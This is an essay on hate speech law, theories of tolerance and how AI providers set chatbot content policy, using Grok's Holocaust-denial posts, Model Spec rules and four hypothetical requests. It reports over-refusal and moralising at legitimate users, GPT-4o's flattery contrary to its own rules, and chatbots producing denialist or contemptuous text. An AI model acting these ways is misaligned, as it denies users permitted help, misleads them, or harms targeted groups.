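# Free Expression, Hate Speech Law and the Meaning of Tolerance in AI Content Policy

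## What is in dispute when a chatbot is asked for hateful text

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on language models, programs that write text in reply to what a user types. Some users ask for hate speech, which attacks people, or incites hatred against them, for a group trait such as race or religion. The provider, the company that builds a model and sets its rules, has to decide in advance how the model should answer. Those decisions make up its content policy, which covers what users may request and what the model may write.

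Countries disagree about which hateful speech to allow. A resident of Ohio may publish an essay denying that the Nazis killed people in gas chambers, because the First Amendment to the United States Constitution protects most hateful opinion from punishment. A resident of Paris who publishes the same essay risks prosecution. Ohio and France have different speech regimes, meaning the laws, courts and doctrines that determine what people may say in a jurisdiction. People in both places use the same model, so a content policy that suits one regime can be too strict or too permissive for the other.

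French prosecutors are already investigating a case of this kind. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau had been used for disinfection against typhus. According to The Independent's *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*, several ministers reported the posts to the Paris prosecutor, who added them to an existing investigation of X, and two rights groups filed a criminal complaint. By May 2026, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*, the investigation covered denial of crimes against humanity. Grok had meanwhile reversed its claim and cited the evidence that Zyklon B killed more than a million people in those chambers. The investigation does not establish that the post was illegal.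 The post was also public, whereas most chatbot replies reach only the person who asked, so the case leaves open how French law treats a private request.

### Tolerance and its limit

People who defend the American rule and people who defend the French one both call their rule tolerant, and both can do so without misusing the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* divides the concept into objection, acceptance and rejection. Rainer Forst, the philosopher most closely associated with this analysis, explains the three components in *Between Domination and Justice*. We speak of tolerating an opinion, a smell or an action only when something about it bothers us; otherwise we are indifferent to it, or we approve. Acceptance requires reasons to put up with it that outweigh the objection without removing it. Rejection requires reasons to stop putting up with it, which must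 be weightier than the original objection and which mark the limit of tolerance.

A tenant who hates a neighbour's trumpet practice, but thinks people should be free to play music at home, tolerates the trumpet. If the neighbour plays at three in the morning, the tenant stops tolerating it because, although the sound is the same, the tenant now has a stronger reason to object.

This analysis yields two boundaries. One separates what a person agrees with from what they find wrong but tolerable, and the other separates the tolerable from the intolerable. An American judge and a French legislator can agree entirely about which opinions are wrong, and may both think Holocaust denial is false and vile, but they disagree about which wrong opinions are intolerable.

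Tolerance can mean restraint, which is putting up with speech one objects to, including hateful speech, by not suppressing it. It can also mean equal standing, which is securing every group's place in society, if necessary by restricting speech that denies it. Take a public demand that a religious minority leave the country. Someone who holds to restraint objects to the demand but tolerates it because citizens must be free to voice even ugly political opinions, and would restrict it only when the words come close to setting off violence. Someone who holds to equal standing may also object to the demand and value free political argument, yet favor restricting it sooner, because they think that declaring that some members of society do not belong harms them even if no violence follows. People on both sides can accept laws against incitement, which is urging others to violence, discrimination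 or hatred, but they disagree about how direct the urging must be and how near the harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar contrast between conceptions of toleration. In the "permission" conception, an authority lets a minority live by its beliefs as long as the minority accepts an inferior position. In the "respect" conception, citizens who disagree deeply still recognise one another as political equals. Equal standing draws on respect. Restraint has the form of permission because it consists in not interfering, but it need not treat anyone as inferior. An American civil libertarian would say that protecting every speaker alike also treats citizens as equals. The two positions therefore match these conceptions only loosely, and both can claim to rest on respect.

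Disputes over hate speech are about whether the state or a company should tolerate the speech, not whether anyone should tolerate the minority. Philosophers discuss the puzzle of the "tolerant racist", who holds back from acting on contempt for another race and so would seem to deserve more credit the stronger the contempt. The usual answer is that racial contempt rests on prejudice, so it is not the kind of objection that tolerance requires, and the racist ought to give up the belief, not merely restrain it. A policy writer who describes a group's presence as something users should "tolerate" makes the mistake of treating prejudice against the group as a valid objection.

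None of this settles where the limit belongs. Toleration is, in the encyclopedia's terms, a normatively dependent concept, meaning that the reasons for objecting, accepting and rejecting must come from outside the concept itself. Philosophers have argued at length about which reasons are good enough. A provider's promise of a "tolerant" chatbot therefore means very little until the provider states and defends its limit.

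### What shapes a model's reply

A provider can write a limit into a chatbot at several points, and different people control them.

Training comes first. The provider trains a program to predict text using an enormous body of writing, then trains it further on conversations so that it replies as an assistant would. Frazier (2026) notes that the choice of training data and the choice of model architecture can each change the output. Training produces tendencies, so nobody can inspect the finished model and find a written rule about hate speech. A tendency to refuse requests for slurs may also lead the model to refuse a historian's question about them.

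Providers also train their models to follow written principles. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. During training, the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so the company does not rely on human feedback alone (Fortune, 2026). The 2023 version drew on sources as different as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s constitution*, the much longer text that replaced it, that the document has a crucial role in training, though they admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

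OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) the company calls the document an interface and not an implementation, and names humans as its main audience: staff, users and policymakers who need to know whether a given behaviour is intended. Its core is a "chain of command", a ranking of instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, has five levels:

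- Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
- System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
- Developer instructions, from the business that builds a product on the model.
- User instructions, from the person typing.
- Guidelines, which context alone can displace. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has thereby lifted the guideline against swearing.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It kept the same ranking, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also describes. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

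When a chatbot is asked for hateful text, a rule's rank matters as much as its wording. OpenAI separates hard rules from defaults, which are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. If a user asks for help with a bomb, the hard rule applies. If a user asks the model to "roast" them, the model should generally comply, because the policy against abuse ranks lower than the request. A ban on racist language would bind both a novelist and a propagandist if it were a hard rule. If it were a default, either could override it by asking, unless another rule prevented this.

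A deployer, the company that offers a product running on a provider's model, adds its own instructions. The provider is often its own deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. These instructions, usually called a system prompt, go to the model with each conversation, and users typically do not see them. Anthropic is unusually open about its prompts and publishes updates to the core ones for its website and phone apps in *System Prompts*. A deployer can narrow what the model will do, as a homework service for children might, or widen it up to the provider's limit, as a tool for crime writers might. The provider can also insert a message that ranks above the deployer's. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that developers may not know such messages exist.

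Filters are separate software outside the model. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Either can block a reply that the model would have given, and the user often cannot tell which component blocked it. OpenAI describes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers around the model only in general terms. It also has usage policies, which apply to people rather than to the model.

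Chatbots do not always follow their makers' published policies. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models comply with their makers' specifications, concludes that significant gaps remain. One example it gives, from outside hate speech, is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to the company's own rules. OpenAI acknowledges such gaps and gives several reasons for them. Training can lag behind a revised text or accidentally teach the wrong thing, it can never cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Anyone judging how a provider handles hateful requests therefore has to examine the model's replies as well as the published rules.

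### A state's ban and a company's refusal

When a state bans speech, it threatens the speaker with punishment, whereas when a model refuses a request, the user remains free to write the text themselves or try another chatbot. American constitutional law reflects this difference, since the First Amendment restrains governments and a private company does not violate it by declining to write something. A provider may therefore refuse to produce a great deal of text that American law protects, but its policy cannot authorise text that the law forbids.

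Refusals can still do harm. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University argues in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) that as more people get their information through chatbots, heavy restriction narrows the range of perspectives they meet. This argument is strong against a rule that several dominant providers share, but weak against one small service's house style, because people can easily go elsewhere. Index campaigned successfully against a British requirement that platforms remove "legal but harmful" content, on the principle that what is legal offline should stay legal online. It was opposing a government forcing companies to remove speech, so its position does not imply that a company must write whatever the law permits.

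Sometimes a company's chatbot refuses a request because the state bans the content. Index notes that Chinese officials have tested language models to weed out criticism of the government and to make sure that the models embody "core socialist values". A user there sees only the chatbot's refusal, not any state ban behind it. Whether the company chose to refuse also matters for tolerance, a word the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves for what people do voluntarily. A provider that follows a legal order is complying with somebody else's limit. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI committed to more transparency when local laws lead it to adapt a model's behaviour significantly.

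A government can tolerate a pamphlet by leaving it alone, but a pamphlet requested from a chatbot does not exist until the model writes it. This problem has no real counterpart in the older debate about the state. If a chatbot is like a word processor, restraint means letting it write. If it is more like a hired ghostwriter, its owner can refuse the job without restricting the customer's freedom. OpenAI leaned toward the word processor view in 2025, when it described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, offered support for that view when he told Index on Censorship that the output depends so heavily on the prompt that it is hard to see how an engineer upstream could be liable for it. Tanya Goodin of the advisory firm EthicAI draws the opposite conclusion because companies design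 the chatbot, build it and choose its training data. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, so the analogy cannot determine policy by itself.

A model asked for hateful text can write it, refuse, or reply with counterspeech, which answers hateful speech with argument, fact or appeal instead of suppressing it. A provider can be too cautious as well as too permissive. Excessive caution leads to over-refusal, which means declining a request that the law and the provider's own policy both allow.

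### Four requests

The difficulties are easier to separate in particular cases. The four below are invented, though two have close parallels in recent French proceedings. In each, the model has to rely on the conversation, which, as OpenAI points out, rarely reveals the user's intent or full situation, or what will happen to the text afterwards.

Request A is for a persuasive essay denying that the Nazis used the Auschwitz gas chambers for murder. The essay would rest on a false premise, but it need not call for any action. French authorities already act against such writing by human authors. Oury (2026), in *Un livre négationniste suscite une plainte pour “contestation de crimes contre l’humanité”*, reports that in July 2026 the interior ministry banned the advertising of a 700-page Holocaust-denial "encyclopedia" and its sale to minors. The anti-racism group SOS Racisme has since filed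 a criminal complaint. The request raises the questions of whether a lie about a past atrocity can cross the limit without a call to action, and whether it matters that the user wants a persuasive essay rather than, for example, a specimen for a history lesson.

Request B is for a social media post calling for the expulsion of a religious minority. The post would be a call to action against living people, and also a political demand of a kind that parties have put to voters. The two can be hard to tell apart even when the author is known and the full text is available. Bouhadjera (2026) reports in *Qu’ils s’en aillent* that an investigating judge in Nanterre has placed the novelist Michel Houellebecq under formal investigation for complicity in incitement to discrimination, hatred or violence, over a 2022 interview. Describing what he took the native French population to want of Muslims,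 Houellebecq included the words "let them leave". His lawyers deny any incitement, even implicit, and a formal investigation is not a conviction. A chatbot has a few seconds to decide and much less context than the judge. It would also be writing a post ready to publish, whereas the judge is assessing what Houellebecq himself said.

Request C comes from a student who wants a summary, for a debate class, of the arguments against a minority's legal claims. Lawyers and legislators make such arguments openly, and reporting an argument differs from endorsing it. The main risk is over-refusal, because the answer must name a group alongside reasons for denying it something it wants, and a crude filter may flag that combination. A model can also fail the student by moralising. OpenAI publishes a comparable example in which a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, and a reply that dwells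 on whether the business is ethical is marked as a violation. Still, some arguments against a group's claims are arguments against its equal standing, and a faithful summary would have to include them.

In Request D, a user asks for dialogue for a racist character in a novel. A novelist needs lines that would be hateful if the author said them personally, because a character who expresses only mild disapproval would not work in the book. But anyone can copy the speech out of the chat and post it without the scene, and anyone can type "this is for a novel" whether or not it is true.

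## Choosing between two meanings of tolerance

Philosophers and judges have argued for more than 150 years about whether governments should let people publish demands like the one in Request B to expel a religious minority. They had human authors and state punishment in mind, so a provider can use their arguments only after checking how each one depends on who is speaking and who is restricting the speech.

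### Truth, time and the listener

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defends restraint on the ground that people are fallible. Anyone who silences an opinion as false decides the question for everyone else, and so assumes that they cannot be mistaken. The opinion may be true. More often it is partly true, and only debate with the prevailing view can bring out the rest of the truth. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it end up holding the truth as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it. Mill argues that officials do not avoid this problem by calling an opinion dangerous instead of false, because whether it is dangerous is also a matter of opinion and just as open to dispute. He does set a limit. A newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

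The argument is weakest for claims that have already been fully debated. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1994), in *A new map of censorship*, defends restraint himself, yet he sees little reason in history to expect racist speech to help refute itself. Jeremy Waldron (2009), the best-known philosophical defender of hate speech laws, goes further in *Libel and Legitimacy*. He points out that Mill regretted the loss of opponents so much that he suggested inventing some. Applied to racism, that would mean cultivating racists to keep egalitarians alert. A follower of Mill can drop this suggestion and keep the rest of the argument, since declining to silence racists doesn't require recruiting them.

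Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared the exchange of ideas to a market in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), a case about leaflets against American military intervention in Russia. People who remember how many "fighting faiths" time has upset, he wrote, will see that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance in competition. Waldron objects that economists can explain why markets produce efficiency and why they may fail to produce justice, but nobody has a comparable explanation for a market in ideas. But Holmes's dissent also allowed the government to step in when speech threatens such immediate interference with the law's purposes that only an immediate check will save the country.

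Justice Louis Brandeis put more emphasis on timing in his 1927 concurrence in *Whitney v. California*, which Milestone Documents reprints. He argued that if citizens can expose a falsehood through discussion before the harm occurs, the remedy is more speech, and that only an emergency justifies repression. In the extract in First Amendment Watch's *History Speaks*, he adds that the harm must be serious as well as imminent. Brandeis also asked for courage, and Vincent Blasi (2000), in *Brandeis and the First Amendment*, reads him as treating the choice between repression and toleration as a test of character.

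In *Dignity and Defamation*, the published version of his 2009 Harvard lectures, Waldron asks who has to show this courage. A lawyer who hates a racist leaflet but defends it anyway risks very little, while the people it attacks have to bring up their children among such things. Waldron also differs from Brandeis on when the harm occurs. Brandeis pictured harm that comes after speech has persuaded somebody to act, which leaves time to reply. But if the harm is a minority family's loss of confidence as it sets out for a walk, it happens when the family reads a racist poster. A quick, loud reply from neighbours might repair some of the damage but cannot prevent it.

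In a 1972 paper, T. M. Scanlon based the case for free expression on listeners rather than speakers. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) reconstructs and partly defends this argument in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*. Scanlon asks what powers citizens could grant a state while still regarding themselves as autonomous, meaning sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons to act. Such citizens know they make mistakes, but they would not let the state prevent those mistakes by controlling what they hear. The state therefore cannot justify restricting speech by citing the harm of coming to believe something false, or the harm people do because speech convinced them that an act was worth performing. It may still punish the act itself. The argument does not protect a recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe gives people a means of killing rather than a reason to kill.

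Scanlon abandoned most of this within a decade, partly because his principle seemed to protect deceptive advertising. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he calls the theory mistaken in important respects. Godfrey-Smith keeps the idea that making up one's mind has a special status and treats advertising as an exception. He concedes that, without Scanlon's ambitious foundations, we may have to weigh free judgment against other goods and harms.

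Hate speech poses a further difficulty for Scanlon's view. He rules out restricting speech because of harms that depend on somebody believing the speaker, but the poster can harm the family even if they don't believe it. A defender of Scanlon could say that the family has only learned what some neighbours think. Waldron would answer that the poster also encourages other neighbours to act on the same opinion.

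### Self-control and enforcement

Lee Bollinger, in *The Tolerant Society* (1986), defended tolerance of extreme speech without claiming that the speech has any value. He had in mind Skokie, an Illinois suburb with many Holocaust survivors, where American Nazis fought in court for the right to march in the late 1970s. Bollinger argued that people tend to punish beliefs they hate more harshly than the danger warrants, and that the same impulse does damage throughout politics and social life. If a society makes itself tolerate extreme speech, which is usually less harmful than tolerating violence, its members learn a self-control that they can use elsewhere. This psychological prediction could be wrong, since citizens might learn indifference instead. The approach also placed a burden on the survivors in Skokie, who needed the lesson less than other people did.

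In *HATE* (2018), Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that words such as "hatred" and "insult" have no fixed boundary, so police and prosecutors must decide what they cover, and they tend to decide as powerful people want. The groups that a law is meant to protect can then become its targets. In 1967 a British court jailed the Black activist Michael Abdul Malik under the Race Relations Act 1965, the country's first statute against inciting racial hatred. Godfrey-Smith also fears that the category of hate speech will expand, and cites the Trump administration's crude attempt to extend it after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, although American law has no such category.

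Waldron thinks this distrust is misplaced. He argues that majorities passed these laws to protect minorities and that officials have mostly administered them responsibly. Britain, for example, requires the Attorney General's consent to a prosecution. He is much less happy with Canada's specialist tribunals, which could act on private complaints. In 1997 Hugh Owens, a corrections officer in Saskatchewan, placed a newspaper advertisement for a bumper sticker that cited biblical passages against homosexuality. A board of inquiry ordered Owens and the newspaper to pay $1,500 to three gay men who had complained. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2006. Careful procedure can reduce the risk that Strossen describes, but it took years to do so in Owens's case.

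### Protecting tolerance from its enemies

Karl Popper set out the paradox of tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates even people who want to destroy tolerance, they may succeed, so it must keep the right to suppress them. People who cite the note often leave out his next point, that suppression would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion can keep intolerant movements in check. He did not treat a doctrine's intolerance as reason enough to ban it, and reserved force for movements that reject argument, forbid their followers to listen to it and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols.

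Godfrey-Smith and Ben Kerr deny that there is a paradox. They define intolerance as interference, at its core attempted coercion or constraint, and separate it by level. A person can consistently be tolerant at the first level, by leaving other people's choices alone, and intolerant at the second, by stopping bullies from interfering with those choices. This works well for threats and assaults but less well for hate speech, because civil argument does not count as interference and Godfrey-Smith thinks that vilification often does not either. A state that banned the Holocaust-denial essay in Request A could not defend the ban simply as protection against interference.

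John Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) whether a just society may limit the liberty of a sect that would deny liberty to others. He argued that the sect cannot complain, because people may complain only about breaches of principles they accept. But others may still suppress it only when, in the passage Godfrey-Smith quotes, they "sincerely and with reason" believe that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. Rawls expected life under free institutions to soften most such sects. His condition is demanding in principle, but a government that wants to ban a movement will usually say that it meets the condition, so somebody independent has to examine the government's reasons.

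In "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" (1937), Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist in American exile, described fascism as a technique for taking power more than a body of ideas. Fascists used the freedoms of press, assembly and party against the democracies that granted them. Debate could not defeat a technique, he reasoned, so democracies had to ban subversive parties, political uniforms and inflammatory propaganda. The Nazi seizure of power makes his argument hard to dismiss, but critics can reply that Weimar courts convicted Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic paper *Der Stürmer*, and he carried on. Perhaps the republic enforced its laws too timidly, but the powers that a militant democracy creates also pass to whoever wins the next election.

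Herbert Marcuse argued in "Repressive Tolerance" (1965) that in a very unequal society, equal tolerance for all opinions keeps the dominant ones dominant. He would have withdrawn tolerance from movements that promote aggression or racial and religious discrimination, and extended it to movements of the left. Dworkin agrees that people without money or influence have little chance of making themselves heard, but concludes that society should find ways to give them a hearing without reducing anyone's existing freedom. Marcuse's proposal would also require someone to sort liberating opinions from repressive ones, and if society is as he describes it, the people with the power to do that are the ones he distrusts.

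### Public assurance and democratic legitimacy

Waldron argues for restricting hate speech even when it does not threaten the state. He starts from Rawls's idea of a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the basic principles of justice and knows that everyone else does too. People rely on that knowledge when they leave home, and they should not have to calculate whether strangers will humiliate or attack them. Waldron calls this confidence "assurance" and compares it to street lighting, a public good that benefits each person individually. Unlike street lighting, assurance cannot be supplied by a utility company. It comes from millions of ordinary citizens, most of whom contribute merely by not undermining it. When the National Guard helped desegregate a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, it gave the pupils protection but not assurance, because they still needed an armed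 escort.

Hateful posters and leaflets undermine the assurance Waldron wants to protect in two ways. Their targets learn that some of their neighbours reject their standing, and other bigots learn that they have company. Frank Collin, who led the Nazis at Skokie, said openly that he wanted to bring fierce antisemites "out of the woodwork". One of Waldron's aims is to isolate bigots, so he is untroubled by the complaint that bans drive hatred underground. He is concerned much more with lasting published material than with slurs spoken in anger, and he does not think offence alone is enough to justify a ban. He does not try to show that bans reduce violence or discrimination. His argument does depend on bans preserving assurance, and he supports that claim with history and examples but does not measure the effect.

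Dworkin's objection is that a state pays for such a ban with part of its right to enforce other laws. The argument in *A new map of censorship* has four steps:

1. A government may force a collective decision on people who disagree only if it made the decision in a way that respects each of them as a free and equal member of the community.
2. A vote is not enough. Each citizen also needs a voice, including the chance to express tastes and prejudices informally, because a community's moral climate shapes its laws more than political speeches do.
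3. A ban on hate speech takes that chance away from the bigot.
4. The government therefore loses its democratic justification for making the bigot obey the laws against discrimination that the majority passes.

Dworkin supports those laws against discrimination. He objects to intervening "upstream", on the opinions that may lead to it.

Waldron answers that Dworkin's argument, taken literally, has absurd results. Britain has hate speech laws, so British police would do wrong to arrest skinheads who beat up a Muslim minicab driver. The United States would be almost the only advanced democracy entitled to enforce a law against discrimination. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) suggest a partial reply to this objection. They define a legitimate law as one that citizens have a moral duty to obey and that the government may punish them for breaking. People have a duty not to murder whatever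 the law is, but they have a duty to drive on the right only because the law requires it. The skinheads therefore did wrong whether or not the law against assault is legitimate, although the state's right to punish them still needs explaining. Dworkin's argument has more force for a detailed rule about hiring, which is closer to the traffic rule.

Waldron next considers a milder claim, that speech bans reduce legitimacy without destroying it. If so, the kind of ban matters. An opponent of an anti-discrimination law might reject the principle of equal concern in the abstract, set out a theory of racial inferiority, claim that the protected group are no better than animals, or compare them in a leaflet to vermin that people exterminate. Most hate speech laws aim at the vicious end of this range and leave room for a temperate statement of similar views. Australia's Racial Hatred Act 1995, for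 example, exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith for a genuine academic, artistic or public-interest purpose. Such a ban might reduce legitimacy very little.

Waldron also suggests, with some hesitation, that certain debates are over, so a society need not tolerate racial abuse as a contribution to a debate about whether races are equal. Owens's case was different because Canadians were still arguing about the legal treatment of same-sex couples when he placed his advertisement. Waldron would also tolerate the Danish cartoons of Muhammad published in 2005, since an attack on a religion's founder is not an attack on the standing of its believers. Dworkin's *The Right to Ridicule* (2006) defends the right to publish the cartoons, arguing that no religion may legislate what everyone can draw.

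Dworkin, in *Reply to Jeremy Waldron*, agrees that legitimacy is a matter of degree but denies that this justifies the bans, because the fact that a defect could have been worse does not excuse it. He doubts that racial questions are settled in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain or the United States. He then attacks the foundation of Waldron's view, arguing that a government must treat every citizen's fate as equally important but a private person may care more about their own children. A government must also leave citizens free to form and express their own convictions about the basis of human dignity, even mistaken ones. Some people believe that atheists cannot be trusted to act morally. Dworkin finds this opinion deeply offensive but says he must accept their right to hold and express it. On this view, the state has no authority to enforce mutual respect, so there is nothing to balance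 against free expression.

Waldron had already answered an earlier version of this point. He asks citizens only to recognise everyone's basic standing, and a parent can do that for a stranger while still favouring their own child. He adds that a government cannot deliver equal treatment alone, since its laws depend on people's willingness to follow them. He is right about parents, but his answer does not resolve Dworkin's point about conviction, because hate speech law silences people who sincerely deny that some group has equal standing.

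The examples in Dworkin's reply are the most useful part for a policy writer. He writes that no party hoping to attract support compares people to cockroaches. People instead claim that Jews invented the Holocaust for their own advantage, or that immigrants should all go back where they came from. Neither statement implies that anyone is less than human, and both are very close to Requests A and B. A ban narrow enough to cause little loss of legitimacy would not cover these statements, and extending it to them would restrict opinions on which parties campaign. Waldron could reply that he is concerned with any public announcement that a group is unworthy of equal citizenship, and that a demand for expulsion qualifies. But he would then have trouble maintaining that the loss of legitimacy is "vanishingly small".

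The dispute continued in a 2017 symposium in *Constitutional Commentary*. In *Viewpoint Discrimination, Hate Speech, and Political Legitimacy*, James Weinstein (2017) argues that a speech ban can sometimes destroy the legitimacy of an anti-discrimination law, but only as applied to people whose ability to object was impaired by the ban. Elsewhere, Rebecca Ruth Gould disputes that vicious expression can be separated from the view expressed. Gould argues that every linguistic sign has both a manner and a viewpoint, so a ban on one restricts the other. Alexander Brown would accept a principled compromise guided by ideals such as reciprocity and mutual respect, and would judge different kinds of hate speech law separately.

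In *Hate Speech and Democratic Citizenship* (2016), Eric Heinze argues that a longstanding, stable and prosperous democracy may not punish citizens for the viewpoints they express in public discourse. He reasons that taking part in that discourse makes them democratic citizens, and that such a state has other ways to protect minorities, including policing, education and anti-discrimination law. He accepts that a weaker democracy may lack these means and can sometimes justify a ban. His later article *Taking Legitimacy Seriously* describes the rival view that hateful expression is itself the harm, so proof of its later effects is irrelevant.

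Heinze's position depends heavily on which countries count as longstanding, stable and prosperous democracies. Waldron notes that Americans have living memories of segregation and racial terror, so a democracy can be old and stable while some of its citizens have good reason to feel insecure. France presumably meets Heinze's criteria, so his position implies that its ban on Holocaust denial would be illegitimate whatever happened there in the 1940s. That is a less comfortable conclusion than the view that each country's history can justify different laws.

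### Whether either meaning is neutral

Both meanings of tolerance burden some people more than others. State restraint treats bigot and target alike by letting both speak, but only the target has to live with the abuse. If the law instead upholds everyone's equal membership of society, officials must decide which opinions deny that membership, and the people who hold those opinions lose something that matters to them.

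Each claim rests on premises that the other side rejects. Brandeis and Scanlon look for harm in what people do after speech persuades them, whereas Waldron thinks speech can harm its targets without persuading anyone, by destroying their confidence that others will treat them decently. Waldron and Dworkin both appeal to dignity, but Waldron thinks people lose it when they lose that confidence, and Dworkin thinks they lose it when the state treats them as too debased to be heard. The two sides also disagree about how far to trust the state. Waldron reads Geoffrey Stone as basing free speech law on suspicion of majorities, and replies that some majorities have protected minorities. Records of who gets prosecuted could change minds about trust, and studies of targets could change minds about harm, but neither would show which kind of dignity should take priority.

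Tolerance might still be a universal value at a more abstract level. Responding to the objection that free speech is a local Western taste, Dworkin admits that believers who think they already know the truth have no reason to accept Mill's argument. But he argues that even a country ruled by prophets or generals owes its people equal concern, and that it cannot claim to show that concern while threatening to jail some of them for speaking. Waldron also starts from equal concern but defends bans on hate speech. International law has room for both ideas, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects expression and also requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The premise that everyone counts equally is widely shared, but people disagree about whether it requires permitting hate speech or restricting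 it, so a provider that adopts either meaning of tolerance takes a side in that dispute.

Some of the disagreement may be temperamental, as Godfrey-Smith admits about his own views. Europeans have often told Dworkin that he would think differently if he had been born in Europe. He replies that explaining where a conviction came from does not show that it is true, and this applies to American convictions too.

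### When a model does the writing

Arguments that depend on a speaker's autonomy change most when a model writes the text. A model does not vote, and a law is no less legitimate because a model could not oppose it. The user has the claim to speak, but it is weaker than a censored pamphleteer's because the user can still publish if the model refuses. The difference is smaller for someone who writes badly or in a second language and relies on the model to be heard. Dworkin also allows that genuine free speech may need more than freedom from legal censorship.

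Arguments based on the interests of listeners apply better to AI models, because a listener can learn from words whether a person or a model wrote them. The student in Request C wants to understand a position, and a refusal would leave the student with less material for judging it. Mill would want the student to hear the arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, so a model's summary is second best, though much better than nothing.

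The user in Request B already has an opinion and wants to influence readers, who have an interest in knowing what a fellow citizen thinks. Fifty posts by that user under invented names would not serve this interest, because they would mislead readers about how many people agree. They would also undermine Holmes's test of truth, which relies on ideas winning real acceptance. Godfrey-Smith accepts in principle that deliberate deception forfeits protection because it undermines the trust that discussion depends on. In practice, he opposes government policing of it because officials can rarely detect insincerity in politics. A provider may have better evidence, at least when a user openly asks for fifty false identities.

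Bollinger's argument mostly doesn't apply to AI, since a model has no angry impulse to control and a company gains no civic virtue by having its model write slurs. Strossen's argument applies almost fully, because under a rule against "hateful" content, the provider's staff and filters determine what counts as hateful, often with no independent appeal for the user.

Waldron's argument depends on publication. Text that one person reads in a private chat does not alter anyone's surroundings, so the argument gives little reason to refuse the novelist in Request D and much more reason to refuse a post written for immediate release. It also gives a provider reason to care about volume, because a tool that produces thousands of leaflets cheaply makes it easier for bigots to assure one another that they are not alone. A case between private and public arises when a member of a minority asks an ordinary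 question and the chatbot responds with unprompted contempt. Nothing has been published, but that person has learned not to count on a service that their neighbours use without a thought.

On Godfrey-Smith's definition, a company that declines to write something is usually not intolerant. He does not count a baker's refusal to make a cake for a gay wedding as interference, and a refusal to write a post is similar. But he treats economic pressure as a borderline case, so the comparison is weaker when the dominant providers all refuse to write the same opinions. It fails when a government has ordered the refusal, and Dworkin's argument about legitimacy then applies again.

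How the provider otherwise treats the user also matters. If it declines Request B but still helps the same user find immigration statistics and draft a letter to a legislator arguing for lower immigration, it is putting up with an opinion it objects to. If it closes the account because of that opinion, or quietly gives the user worse answers on unrelated subjects, it is penalising the user for what they think, which is much closer to interference than declining to write the post.

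## Checking the request against American law

To win a conviction over a text, an American prosecutor has to show that the words fit one of a few categories of speech, such as incitement or threats, that the First Amendment has traditionally left unprotected. Proving that the text is hateful is not enough, and the same tests apply to a racist text as to any other.

### The categories a state may punish

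The modern test for incitement comes from a case about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a farm, where a cameraman filmed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. MTSU's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)* describes antisemitic and anti-Black remarks and talk of possible "revengeance". Brandenburg also said on film that Black Americans should go back to Africa and Jews to Israel. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

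The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1969, in an opinion that FindLaw reprints. Ohio's statute punished "mere advocacy". Under the Court's test, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)*, a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. The prosecution must therefore prove intent, imminence and likelihood.

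Imminence is usually the hardest of these to prove. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), police were clearing a street after a campus antiwar protest when a demonstrator said the crowd would take it again later. The Court treated this as, at most, a call for illegal action at some indefinite time, and threw out the conviction. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), it protected a speech in which Charles Evers, a Mississippi civil rights leader, told a crowd that people who broke a boycott of white merchants would have their necks broken. Any violence came weeks or months later. People read an online post at different times and in different places, so it will rarely incite imminent illegal action.

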